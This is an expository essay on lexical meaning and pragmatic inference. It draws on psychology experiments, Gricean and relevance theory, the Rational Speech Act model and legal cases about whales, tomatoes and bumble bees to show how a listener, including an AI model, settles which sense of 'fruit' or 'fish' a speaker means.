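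Mazzuca and colleagues asked 48 laypeople and 62 chemists whether sentences such as "X is a type of water" were acceptable. The chemists accepted this sentence for the waters in the study about as often as the laypeople did, but they were more likely to accept that the same liquids were "only partly water." The chemists seem to have gained a stricter sense of the word through their expertise while keeping the ordinary one. Knowing that a user is a chemist is therefore weak grounds for an assistant to use the chemist's sense when that user asks for a glass of water.

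### Water in one sense and not in another

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people directly about Twin Earth, which Malt had not done, and about similar cases involving gold and tigers. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about one substance or animal that differed from the familiar kind in its inner nature. It looked and behaved exactly like the familiar kind in half of the stories, but not in the other half.

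Participants then chose the statement they agreed with most: that the thing was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was a member in one sense but ultimately not in another. When appearances matched, they answered as follows:

| Case | A member in one sense, not in another | A member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

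Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer about water. When the liquid did not look like water, 81 percent said it was not water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the mixed statement separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. For things that matched in appearance, average agreement was 4.7 that there was a sense in which the thing belonged to the kind and 4.4 that there was a sense in which it did not.

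These results are evidence against the assumption that everyone shares Putnam's intuition, but they are weaker evidence that *water* has two senses. Both averages are only a little above the midpoint of 4. The mixed statement was also the only one that let an unsure person avoid a yes or no. And participants read at the end of the stories that the difference was immaterial for any purpose except scientific classification, which comes close to suggesting that there is a scientific answer and a practical one.

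*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) describes a further test of the two-sense view. Its 600 participants also read about newly discovered samples that looked the same as a familiar kind but differed in deep structure, and they answered one of several types of question about whether the sample belonged to that kind. The results fitted the view that underlying nature is the only criterion, not the two-sense view. Since the stories were so similar, differences in how the researchers worded the questions are a likely reason for the conflicting results, though perhaps not the only one.

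Other studies support neither side completely. In one set of three experiments, ordinary speakers gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and they were more willing to count a new sample the more closely it resembled the standard ones. Answers may also vary between populations. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country comparison in which Indian and Indonesian participants relied less on chemical structure than Americans did in a case about water.

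Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, object that many of these experiments ask people what a word refers to, which collects their opinions about language, and those opinions may be wrong. They would rather test theories against how people use the words, preferably by getting people to produce the words themselves. The objection is especially strong for requests, because a person who asks for ten fruits is using the word "fruit" and may never have formed an opinion about what it refers to.

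### How far a stated purpose moves the boundary

If people have two criteria for what a word covers, the setting should influence which one they use. Tobia and colleagues tested this with 456 people. Some read that a university science department had to supply its students with water for practical tests. Others read that a town required approval for home pools filled with water. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the Twin Earth liquid was water. Parallel stories covered gold and tigers. Agreement was higher in the town than in the science department. The effect was reliable but small, and the setting explained about 4 percent of the variation in ratings.

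The researchers found similar results with a more realistic case, genetically modified laboratory salmon that looked and tasted like ordinary salmon. People were more willing to call the fish salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about laboratory testing. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the result held for 150 people recruited online and for 193 graduate students, most of them at elite universities.

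The useful measure for a request is the context shift, the change in how often a reader includes a disputed item when the context moves from everyday to technical. Psychologists measured something close to it in an experiment on eight ordinary categories, including fruit and fish. They gave 60 students at the University of Chicago lists of 24 items per category and asked which items belonged. A third of the students were given no purpose for the task, a third were given a practical one, such as arranging a mail-order catalog so that people could find things, and a third were given a technical one, such as advising a government agency on a regulation. The researchers expected students with a technical purpose to draw tighter boundaries.

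| Category | Items included, no purpose | Practical purpose | Technical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 40% | 45% | 42% |
| Fish | 29% | 33% | 33% |
| Vegetable | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| Tool | 52% | 45% | 50% |
| All eight categories | 47% | 49% | 49% |

The stated purpose made almost no difference to fruit or fish. But the averages could stay the same even if students swapped items, for instance by dropping lobster from the fish and adding sea horse. The researchers therefore compared the answers with typicality ratings from 40 other students. For fruit and fish, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 whatever the purpose. This makes large swaps unlikely, although a change in one or two of the 24 items, such as the whale, could go unnoticed.

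The same experiment helps explain why people change their minds about borderline items such as olives. Giving students a fixed purpose did not make their answers steadier. After three to four weeks, they repeated 90 percent of their answers when they had no purpose, 91 percent with the practical purpose and 89 percent with the technical one. A fixed purpose should have helped if people were imagining a different context each time, so much of the uncertainty about borderline items seems to come from the categories themselves.

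The researchers suspected that students had ignored the stories, so they asked 40 new students to explain the situation aloud and think about their approach before starting. The technical purpose still did not make category boundaries sharper, and disagreement was higher under it, at 21 percent against 17 percent. When another 40 students could answer in degrees instead of yes or no, those with the technical purpose were no more likely to treat category membership as all or nothing.

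One story did change what students counted as *furniture*. When they were sorting a department store's stock, they left out appliances such as refrigerators and dishwashers more often than the typicality ratings predicted, apparently because they were thinking of where stores keep these things. The store gave them a ready-made classification, which abstract instructions to be fair or precise did not provide.

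The technical stories were also limited as a test of *fruit* because they concerned trade and regulation, and a trade official may have good reason to use the cook's category. No one told the students to think like botanists, even though tomato, cucumber, eggplant and acorn were on the list. In unpublished experiments by other psychologists, people who took a biologist's point of view gave less weight to appearance in deciding what to call an egg than people who took a sculptor's. The point of view could therefore change whether people preferred to use the word for a chocolate egg, which looks like an egg, or a scrambled egg, which is made from one.

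These experiments suggest that people change what a word covers when the context supplies another classification they already know. "For a biology lesson" does this for *fruit*, but "for an official report" may not. An assistant that switches to botany whenever a request sounds formal would be going beyond what people do.

### Two senses or one graded sense

The experiments leave two main explanations of how a word's use can depend on both appearance and inner nature. On the two-sense account, *water* has separate criteria, and a liquid can fully meet one and completely fail the other. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend a version in which a natural kind term's meaning changes with the conversational setting. On the graded account, the word has one sense that combines many properties, and a thing belongs to the extent that it has them. Context can change how much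 each property counts.

Tobia and colleagues distinguish graded categories from words with two senses by the judgments people should make. Something with only some of the features of a chair is "sort of" a chair. If "water" has two senses, the Twin Earth liquid is clearly water in one sense and clearly not in the other. The researchers also propose a test that could count against their own interpretation, using a man who is 5 feet 11 inches tall, a borderline case of a single graded property. If people readily say that he is tall in one sense and not in another, then their agreement with the same kind of sentence about water is only weak evidence that "water" has two senses.

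The graded account explains most everyday judgments well. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed the answers McCloskey and Glucksberg had collected and found that people were more likely to say yes the more typical an item was of its category, following a threshold curve. Some biological items, such as whales and bats, departed from the curve because their appearance didn't match their technical classification. The two-sense account is more helpful for these items and for tomatoes. In an experiment by Machery and Seppälä, some people agreed both that tomatoes are vegetables in a sense and that in a sense they are not really vegetables.

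Which account is better may therefore depend on the word, and even on the item. *Organic* plainly has two senses, *furniture* looks like one graded category, and *fruit* has both a graded everyday sense and a botanical one.

On the two-sense account, an assistant has to choose a sense before it picks any items. The wrong sense can spoil the whole answer, as it did when the parent received okra and eggplant, and answering "sort of" to "Is a tomato a fruit?" would be misleading. On the graded account, the assistant starts with the best examples and adds less typical ones only as the request requires. A misjudgment adds one or two doubtful items, such as an avocado among the grapes and apples. "Sort of" is a reasonable answer to whether bookends are furniture, and a scientific definition would not improve it.

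## How listeners work out which meaning a speaker intends

A parent who asks for "ten fruits for a lunch box" doesn't say which sense of *fruit* they mean, but a human helper would rarely need to ask. The helper uses what linguists call pragmatic inference, working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and the speaker's likely aims.

A helper asked to put fruit in a lunch box has to leave out okra, although botanists count it as a fruit. A cook's helper asked to get fruit for a pie may have to accept rhubarb, which botanists don't count as a fruit. These are different puzzles about how listeners work out what a speaker means, and some accounts of pragmatic inference explain one well and the other badly.

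### Grice's cooperative principle

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated conversation as a joint activity whose purpose both people recognize. His cooperative principle is that each should contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He divided it into four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
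- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice thought people expect the same of practical help as of conversation. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed an oven cloth yet, though it may be useful later. An assistant that suggests raw eggplant for a lunch box makes a mistake like handing over the cloth too early, since eggplant is a good ingredient for some other occasion.

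Grice used the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys beyond what the words say. A driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut. The driver can therefore conclude that he thinks it may be open. Grice required that a hearer be able to reach a conversational implicature by an argument of this kind, even if in practice the hearer grasps it at once. If *fruit* has its botanical meaning, the argument for the lunch box goes like this:

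1. The parent asked for fruits, and okra is a fruit.
2. The parent is presumably cooperating, so the lunch box must matter to the request.
3. It matters only if the parent wants things that a child would eat from a lunch box.
4. The parent can expect the listener to see this and has done nothing to prevent it.
5. The parent therefore means fruits of that kind, which leaves out okra.

Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. A parent who adds "botanical fruits, please, it's for science day" cancels this one, which makes okra acceptable again.

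Grice's account is harder to apply to rhubarb. An implicature adds to what the speaker said, but it doesn't change which things the word *fruit* is true of. Grice did discuss speakers who say something plainly false to convey something else, as in "You are the cream in my coffee," but a cook who calls rhubarb a fruit isn't using a figure of speech.

The obvious solution is to give *fruit* a second, culinary sense, but listeners would still have to work out which sense the speaker intends, and that is most of their task. Grice accepted that some expressions have several senses. To know what someone said with the words "in the grip of a vice", a hearer has to decide whether "vice" means a bad habit or a tool. He didn't explain how hearers decide, and he preferred not to add senses to an expression when one sense and an implicature would explain its use.

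### Meanings adjusted to the occasion

In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, listeners do not try the literal meaning first. Wilson (2003), in *Relevance and lexical pragmatics*, argues that listeners use a single process to adjust the meaning of almost every word they hear. The word "bird" brings different kinds of bird to mind when a speaker mentions a bird perching on a gardener's spade and when a speaker mentions a bird that was delicious at Christmas. Wilson calls this narrowing. In broadening, a speaker uses a word for things outside its strict meaning, as when people call any vacuum cleaner a Hoover. Narrowing and broadening both produce an ad hoc concept, a category the listener builds for one occasion.

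The listener treats the word's stored meaning as a clue, considers interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stops at the first one that is as relevant as the situation led them to expect. In Wilson's example, Peter suggests visiting his aunt in the hospital, and Mary answers, "I have a temperature." Everyone has a temperature, so Peter learns nothing from the literal reading. Because he is already thinking about hospital visits, he quickly takes Mary to mean a temperature high enough to make the visit unwise, and he considers no further interpretations.

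In the same way, "lunch box" brings to mind school, small portions and food that children eat raw. The listener narrows *fruit* to things like grapes and apple slices and stops there, because that answers the request. This excludes lemons as well as okra. Wilson notes that a speaker can narrow a word in some respects while broadening it in others, which also accounts for rhubarb. A cook who started from the botanical meaning could drop okra and add rhubarb in a single adjustment.

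Wilson's evidence includes experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. People's judgments of how typical an example was of its category varied with the context and from one occasion to another. People could also rank examples of categories that were new to them, such as things that can fall on your head. Both results suggest that people assemble categories as they need them.

These findings don't contradict the Chicago experiment, in which a stated purpose barely changed which items students counted as fruit. The students were deciding what belongs to a category, whereas a listener is deciding what a speaker wants. A person can leave lemons off a lunch-box list without denying that a lemon is a fruit. So an assistant can adapt well to requests without a new definition of *fruit* for each one.

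Relevance theory allows for both a stored culinary sense and an adjustment made on the spot. Carston (2010) describes the theory as an account of the mental processes involved in understanding an utterance. In a chapter on ad hoc concepts, Carston takes these occasion-specific senses to be the source of much polysemy, where one word has several related senses. Wilson adds that a use can become regular enough to turn into an extra sense, and that this may have happened for some speakers but not others. Even a listener with a stored culinary sense would have to narrow it to leave out lemons.

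The theory's weakness is that it provides no measure of mental effort or of how much relevance is enough, so it can explain afterwards why a listener stopped at grapes, but could have explained stopping at avocados just as easily.

### Tolerated imprecision

People often say things that are not quite true, and nobody objects. In an example from *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, someone says that Mary was here by three when she arrived at 3:02. Another speaker reports five hundred people at a rally when there were 489. On Lasersohn's account in *Pragmatic Halos*, the words keep their strict meaning in such cases, and the sentence is close enough to the truth for practical purposes. The halo is the set of things that differ from the strict meaning in ways that don't matter at the time. Speakers can use words such as "exactly", "all" and "perfectly" to signal how precise they mean to be.

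Halos help to explain why the parent might accept cherry tomatoes as the tenth fruit. A parent who asked for "exactly ten" would be less likely to accept them. But "strictly speaking" can change the criterion for *fruit*. People who say that a tomato is "strictly speaking a fruit" usually mean that it is one in botany, not that it meets the kitchen criterion when that is applied more carefully.

Tolerance can only add things to a category, so it might explain why cooks count rhubarb as a fruit, but not why they exclude okra. Even if *fruit* had only a botanical meaning, rhubarb might be close enough to a fruit for someone baking a pie. Okra would still be a fruit, however tolerant the cook was. The cook's category is therefore not the botanist's category plus a halo of things close enough to count.

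A speaker's reaction to a correction can help show whether they were speaking loosely or using a word in a different sense. Someone who said that something happened "by three" will usually concede that it was really 3:02. A grower who sells organic carrots concedes nothing when a chemist points out that all carrots are organic, because the grower was using a different sense of the word. *Fruit* falls between these cases. Some cooks who call rhubarb a fruit would agree that it is really a vegetable, while others would not accept the botanical classification as a correction.

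*The Dynamics of Loose Talk* considers whether "9 o'clock" might have an extra sense covering 8:55 to 9:05. If it did, it would also need a sense for every longer and shorter interval. This is a good reason to explain loose clock times by tolerance rather than by extra senses, but a weak one for treating *organic* the same way, since *organic* needs only two main senses.

Wilson objects that "standards of precision" explain little until someone says how listeners set them. If a lecture is due to run from five to six, a student with several lectures that day won't mind if it starts a few minutes late and ends a few minutes early, but will mind if it starts early and ends late by the same amount. A sound engineer about to broadcast the lecture needs more accuracy than the student. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* similarly objects that Lasersohn did not discuss the pragmatics of loose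 talk at all. A listener often needs to know the reason for a request before setting the standard, as with the anchovy sauce in the host's "no fish" dinner.

### Common ground and audience design

Common ground is the knowledge that a speaker and listener take themselves to share. A guest's fish allergy may be part of it when a host talks to a friend, but probably not when the host talks to a stranger. In *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) argue that speakers design what they say for particular listeners and that listeners make use of this. A listener can make what they call the design assumption, which is that the speaker had good reason to expect *this* listener to find the intended meaning, and only that one.

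In an experiment on the Stanford campus, a researcher showed students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan with his budget director, David Stockman, and asked one of two questions. When he asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When he asked whether they had "any idea at all" who this man was, only two of 20 people thought he meant Reagan. Both questions contained the words "this man", and the students worked out which man he meant from whether he seemed to expect them to know the answer.

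Clark and Murphy list three sources of common ground, each of which can settle the meaning of *fruit*:

| Source | How it could settle *fruit* |
|---|---|
| Belonging to the same community | Two botanists at a conference can expect each other to know the botanical sense |
| Experiencing something together | Two people packing a lunch box can both see what the fruit is for |
| Earlier conversation | One person has already said that tomatoes count |

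When a new user sends a short message, the assistant may have only the first source, and the community may be as broad as everyone who speaks English. The design assumption then favors the everyday sense. A careful user who wanted botanical fruits would have said so, because they could not reasonably expect the assistant to guess this from "a list of fruits". The argument is weaker when users misjudge what information the assistant has. For example, a pupil with a botany worksheet on the desk may forget that the assistant can't see it.

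Speakers also choose how specific a name to use. They generally call a sparrow "the bird" but should call a penguin "the penguin", because "the bird" might suggest something that flies and sings. In experiments by Murphy and Brownell, people categorized typical objects fastest by general names such as *bird*, but categorized atypical ones faster by specific names such as *penguin* than by general ones.

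People rate tomatoes as atypical fruit. They may name them as they name penguins, which they tend to call "penguins" rather than "birds". If so, someone who wanted a tomato would probably say "tomato", and a person who says "fruit" probably wants something else.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model (RSA) turns this argument about names into arithmetic. The basic version comes from Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out as three equations, one for each of three imaginary people:

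```
Literal listener:     L0(s | u)  ∝  P(s) × T(u, s)
Speaker:              S1(u | s)  ∝  exp( α × ( log L0(s | u) − C(u) ) )
Pragmatic listener:   L1(s | u)  ∝  P(s) × S1(u | s)
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- **s** is a state, meaning something the speaker might want to convey. In the example below, it is the object the speaker has in mind.
- **u** is an utterance, here a single word.
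- **L0(s | u)** is the probability that the literal listener gives to state *s* after hearing *u*. **L1(s | u)** is the same for the pragmatic listener.
- **S1(u | s)** is the probability that a speaker who means *s* will choose *u*.
- **P(s)** is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone speaks.
- **T(u, s)** is 1 if the utterance is true of the state and 0 if it is false.
- **C(u)** is the cost of the utterance. Long or awkward words may cost more.
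- **α** is the rationality parameter. The higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best available word.
- **∝** means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1.
- **log** and **exp** are the logarithm and its inverse. With α at 1 and no costs they cancel out, so the speaker picks each word in proportion to the chance that the literal listener would understand it correctly.

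The literal listener knows only what the words mean. The speaker imagines talking to that listener and prefers words that will get the message across. The pragmatic listener hears a word and asks what would have led such a speaker to choose it.

In the worked example, an apple and a tomato are on a table, and a speaker who wants one of them can say only "fruit" or "tomato". Both objects are fruit in the botanical sense, and the speaker is equally likely to want either. The model applies no penalty for using either word, and α is 1. All the numbers are illustrative.

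1. **Literal listener.** "Fruit" is true of both objects, so each gets 0.5. "Tomato" is true only of the tomato, which gets 1.
2. **Speaker.** Someone who wants the apple has to say "fruit". Someone who wants the tomato can say "fruit", which works half the time, or "tomato", which always works. The scores of 0.5 and 1 become probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.
3. **Pragmatic listener.** "Fruit" has probability 1 from a speaker who wants the apple and 1/3 from one who wants the tomato. The apple's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), which is 0.75.

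| Word heard | Literal listener: apple | Literal listener: tomato | Pragmatic listener: apple | Pragmatic listener: tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fruit" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "Tomato" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The listener leans toward the everyday reading of *fruit*, even though the calculation uses the botanist's definition throughout and includes nothing about sweetness or dessert. The listener favors the apple because a speaker who wanted the tomato had a better word for it.

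A strong enough prior can reverse the result. If the speaker is making pasta sauce and the listener gives the tomato a prior probability of 0.8, that probability falls to about 0.57 after the listener hears the word "fruit".

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's equation combines truth, informativeness and economy, which they match to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The basic equation has no separate term for Relation, the maxim that mattered most for the lunch box. Researchers can add Relation by having the listener infer which question the speaker is trying to answer.

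### Frank and Goodman's experiment

Frank and Goodman tested the model on sets of three objects that differed in two features, such as color and shape. When the set is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the model predicts that listeners who hear "blue" will favor the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". If all three objects are equally likely before the speaker says anything, the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

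Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and divided them into three groups. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another 263 people heard a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. The remaining 276 made the same bet knowing only that the speaker had used a word they didn't understand. This last group's bets measured which objects people expected a speaker to mention, and the researchers used them as the prior.

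The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the average bets about words and at 0.99 with those about objects. Some predictions were easy because a word was true of only one object or was false of an object. When the researchers removed predictions of 0 and 100 percent, the correlation for listeners was 0.87. The prior alone correlated at only 0.19 with listeners' bets. The researchers fixed α at 1 rather than tuning it to improve the fit.

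This is strong evidence that listeners, on average, consider what else a speaker could have said. It is weaker evidence about how they interpret *fruit*, because nobody in the experiment had to choose between two senses of *blue*. The researchers also specified the objects and the words, whereas someone who asks an assistant for ten fruits could have phrased the request in many other ways.

### Choosing between senses by Bayes' rule

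If the basic model contains only the botanical definition of *fruit*, it can't interpret the word as including rhubarb. *Fruit* is false of rhubarb under that definition, so the literal listener gives rhubarb a probability of 0, and no later step can raise it. *$(RSA)^2$* (2025) proves that this holds for any interpretation that is incompatible with the literal meaning. To handle figurative language, it uses a listener who also considers the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) replaces literal truth in the speaker's equation with what the norms of a given speech act allow the speaker to say.

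The rhubarb example has a simpler solution, since the cook is neither joking nor exaggerating. The listener can infer which of two senses of *fruit* the cook means. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each sense given the evidence is its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the cook means that sense, divided by the sum of these products for both senses.

Suppose that 90 percent of people who ask an assistant for fruits mean the everyday sense and 10 percent mean the botanical sense. Of those who mean the everyday sense, 2 percent would add a phrase like "for my botany worksheet", as this user did, compared with 60 percent of those who mean the botanical sense. These numbers are also illustrative.

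| Sense | Prior | Probability of the phrase | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| Botanical | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.77 |

Out of 1,000 requests, 900 would be everyday and 100 botanical. The phrase would appear in 18 of the everyday requests and 60 of the botanical ones, so 60 of the 78 requests containing it would be botanical.

The worksheet phrase raises the probability of the botanical sense from 0.1 to 0.77 because it is 30 times as likely under that sense as under the other. A phrase that is equally likely under both, as "for an official report" may be, would leave the probability at 0.1. If only 1 percent of requests were botanical, the worksheet phrase would raise the probability to just 0.23. Whether 0.77 is high enough to act on depends on how much a wrong reading would harm the user.

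Listeners can also use facts about the speaker. A botanist is more likely than other people to mean the botanical sense of a word at work, but probably not when packing a child's lunch, just as the Italian chemists kept the ordinary sense of *water*.

Listeners adapt to individual speakers. Scontras and colleagues describe a study by Sebastian Schuster and Judith Degen in which listeners needed very little evidence to change their expectations about how a speaker used *might* and *probably*. In the model that best explained the results, listeners revised their beliefs about both what the words meant to that speaker and which words the speaker preferred. The study concerned speakers' habits rather than their expertise, so it gives more support for interpreting *fruit* from how a botanist has already used the word than from the botanist's job title.

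In other experiments, pairs of people took turns describing abstract shapes to each other and settled on shared names, which were often shorter than their first descriptions. Similarly, a user might tell an assistant early on that peppers count as fruit for a seed-saving project. The assistant should then keep using that shared definition until the user drops it.

### What the modeler has to supply

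The apple's probability was 0.75 partly because the example left out the word "apple". If the speaker can say "apple", a speaker who wants the apple also has a better word than "fruit" and says "fruit" only a third of the time. Each object's probability is then 0.5 again, and the preference for the everyday reading disappears. A modeler can produce or remove the effect by choosing which words to include.

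The model's equations allow truth to come in degrees, which can restore the listener's preference for the apple. If *fruit* is fully true of an apple but only 0.3 true of a tomato, a listener who hears "fruit" gives the apple a probability of about 0.70, even when the speaker could have said "apple". But the modeler has now put the everyday category into the definition of *fruit*, so the model no longer explains where that category comes from.

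Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed method for choosing the alternatives. Some experiments use a fixed list of words, but an open conversation has no such list. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) used a language model to generate alternative clues for a guessing game, which avoids writing lists by hand. In one case, though, the pragmatic calculation made the guess worse, probably because of the alternatives the model generated.

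Modelers also need a source for the priors. Frank and Goodman measured theirs with a separate group of people, and other researchers have asked participants directly how likely various situations are. When neither is practical, modelers often treat all states as equally likely, which is clearly wrong for apples and okra in a lunch box. Good priors are not enough on their own. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, found that three language models, since superseded, had human-like priors about prices but still interpreted numbers more literally than people did.

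Researchers usually set α by fitting it to the data, because they have no independent way to measure how rational a speaker is. In the original two-word example, raising α from 1 to 4 increases the apple's probability from 0.75 to about 0.94, even though the words and objects stay the same.

Relevance theorists might also object that listeners don't begin with a literal interpretation, though the first equation seems to require it. Wilson points out that someone who hears "That book puts me to sleep" may never wonder whether the speaker literally fell asleep. Scontras and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that RSA describes the problem a listener has to solve, not the mental steps involved. The reply is fair, but it means that a good fit to people's answers is not evidence that they reason in three stages.

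The 0.9 prior for the everyday sense may be the hardest number to justify for an assistant. It should be based on how often that assistant's own users mean the everyday sense when they ask for fruits. A recipe service and a botany course would need different priors, and a general-purpose assistant serves both kinds of user.

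## How courts and food regulators have chosen between the two meanings

Unlike most people, judges have to defend their reading of words like *fruit* or *fish*, because money or legal protection can depend on it and the losing side will want reasons. American courts have had to decide whether everyday words in statutes covered whales, tomatoes and bumble bees. Regulators can avoid such disputes by writing their own definitions.

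American judges start from the ordinary-meaning canon, a rule of thumb that tells them to give words in legal texts the meaning an ordinary speaker would give them. Technical words are the exception, since they may have a definition in the statute itself or a special sense in a trade or science. In an essay for the Columbia Law Review, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse give the usual justification, that the public should be able to read the law and rely on it. They also report that citations of "ordinary meaning" in US cases have tripled over fifty years.

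A word's ordinary meaning depends on who is reading. Tobia notes in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) that US courts read the words of a patent as an ordinary practitioner of the craft would, not as the general public would.

### Whale oil in New York

In 1818 New York had a new law requiring inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state. The penalty for evading it was $25 a barrel. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty. Judd argued that a whale is not a fish, so the law did not cover its oil.

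Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly counted whale oil as fish oil. Judd's main witness, the leading naturalist and former senator Samuel Mitchill, testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The comparison holds exactly on a modern family tree, but it no longer helps Judd, because the smallest branch that includes both salmon and lungfishes also includes whales and people.

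People disagreed even about the everyday meaning of "fish". In *Trying Leviathan*, a review of D. Graham Burnett's book about the case, Anderson (2010) reports that New Yorkers generally used the word for any sea creature, while New Englanders, who hunted whales, tended to distinguish whales from fish. A whaling captain named Preserved Fish testified that whales were not fish.

The law was so recent that the court could also hear from the people behind it. Gideon Lee, the tanner who first proposed it, said he had meant to include whales. Peter Sharpe, the legislator who got it passed, had understood it to cover only fish oil in the narrow sense.

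The jury took 15 minutes to find for the inspector. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so we have to infer the reason from the arguments they heard. The verdict fits New York usage, but also Anderson's view that Judd looked like he was trying to cheat the state. Ritvo's *All the Fish of the Sea*, another review of the book, stresses the commercial interests of the oil merchants, who wanted to escape inspection, and of their customers, often owners of large tanneries, who wanted the oil inspected.

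Judd asked for a new trial. Meanwhile, as Marcus (2018) recounts in *Whales on trial*, whale-oil merchants lobbied the legislature, which exempted their product. The presiding judge then refused the new trial. He reasoned that if the legislature had to narrow the law, the old version must have covered whale oil. This inference is weak because legislators also amend a law when they think a court has misread it. Sharpe had also testified to the narrow reading before any verdict.

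### Tomatoes under a tariff

The US tariff act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on "vegetables in their natural state, or in salt or brine" and none on "fruits, green, ripe, or dried." In the spring of 1886 the Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies. Edward Hedden, who collected customs at the port of New York, charged them the duty, and the family sued to get it back.

The Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, describes the evidence in the trial court. The importers' lawyer read out dictionary definitions of *fruit* and *vegetable*, then asked two men with 30 years in the produce business whether either word had a special meaning in the trade. Both said in substance that neither did, although one added that the trade applied "fruit" only to plants or parts of plants that contain seeds. Hedden's lawyer then read out the dictionary entries for pea, eggplant, cucumber, squash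 and pepper, and the importers' side followed with those for potato, turnip, carrot and other vegetables.

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1889), the trial judge in the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for Hedden. He reasoned that legislators choose the words of a tariff for the community at large, and that the community called tomatoes vegetables, not fruit, whatever botanical definitions dictionaries might give.

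The Supreme Court agreed in 1893. Justice Gray wrote that without evidence of a special trade meaning, the words had to take their ordinary meaning, which judges were expected to know for themselves. He accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, like cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But he noted that people grow all of these in kitchen gardens and eat them with the main part of dinner, whereas they generally eat fruit as dessert.

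Gray's test classifies a food by the occasion on which people eat it, which is the second of the two systems that Ross and Murphy found in American students. By that test, the use of rhubarb in pie would be evidence that rhubarb is a fruit. Gray also limited the question to tomatoes "considered as provisions", so the ruling did not contradict botany. It might not have applied to an importer of tomato seed or herbarium specimens.

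The ruling's weak point is its evidence. The court treated dictionaries only as aids to its own memory and consulted no survey of shoppers. This probably did little harm in the case of tomatoes, since few Americans in 1893 would have served them for dessert. But it would be a poor way to settle the meaning of a word when communities disagree about it, as New Yorkers and New Englanders did over whales.

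### Bumble bees under a definition of fish

Everyday speakers and biologists agree that a bumble bee is not a fish. The dispute over bees in California arose from a definition the legislature had written for other purposes.

The California Endangered Species Act of 1984 lets the state's Fish and Game Commission protect any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant". The act does not define *fish*, but Section 45 of the wider Fish and Game Code defines it as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian" or any of their parts or eggs. Another section applies that definition throughout the code unless the context requires otherwise.

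In 2018, conservation groups asked the California Fish and Game Commission to list four species of bumble bee as endangered. The commission accepted them as candidates the next year, and almond growers and other farm groups sued. A trial judge sided with the farm groups, holding that "invertebrate" in section 45 clearly meant only marine invertebrates. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022).

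They began with the canon and its exception: judges usually give words their ordinary meaning, but where the legislature has supplied a technical definition, they follow it. That put invertebrates among the fish. It did not yet settle the case, because the court agreed that section 45 was ambiguous about animals that live on land. Three further reasons decided it:

- The other groups named in section 45 have members on land. The pill bug is a crustacean, and some salamanders never need a pond.
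- The commission had listed a land snail, the Trinity bristle snail, in 1980. The 1984 act carried existing listings over, and the snail could qualify only as a "fish".
- California courts read conservation laws generously, to serve their protective purpose.

The farm groups also had good arguments. When legislators added invertebrates to section 45 in 1969, the agencies that supported the change spoke of starfish, sea urchins and sponges. The draft of the 1984 act listed invertebrates separately, but the state senate removed the word, and a senate committee then described the bill as excluding all invertebrates. The act also lists amphibians separately, which would be unnecessary if *fish* already included them.

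The court answered each argument. The agencies' examples also included worms, not all of which live in water. The wildlife department had told legislators that section 45 already covered invertebrates, so the deletion changed nothing, and the committee had made a mistake. Judges try to avoid readings that make a word redundant, but they are not required to.

The snail is the court's best evidence that a legal "fish" can live on land. It is weaker evidence about insects, because a snail is a mollusk and section 45 names mollusks separately. But to exclude bees, a judge would have to say that "mollusk" covers land animals and that "invertebrate", in the same list, does not, and nothing in the wording suggests that difference.

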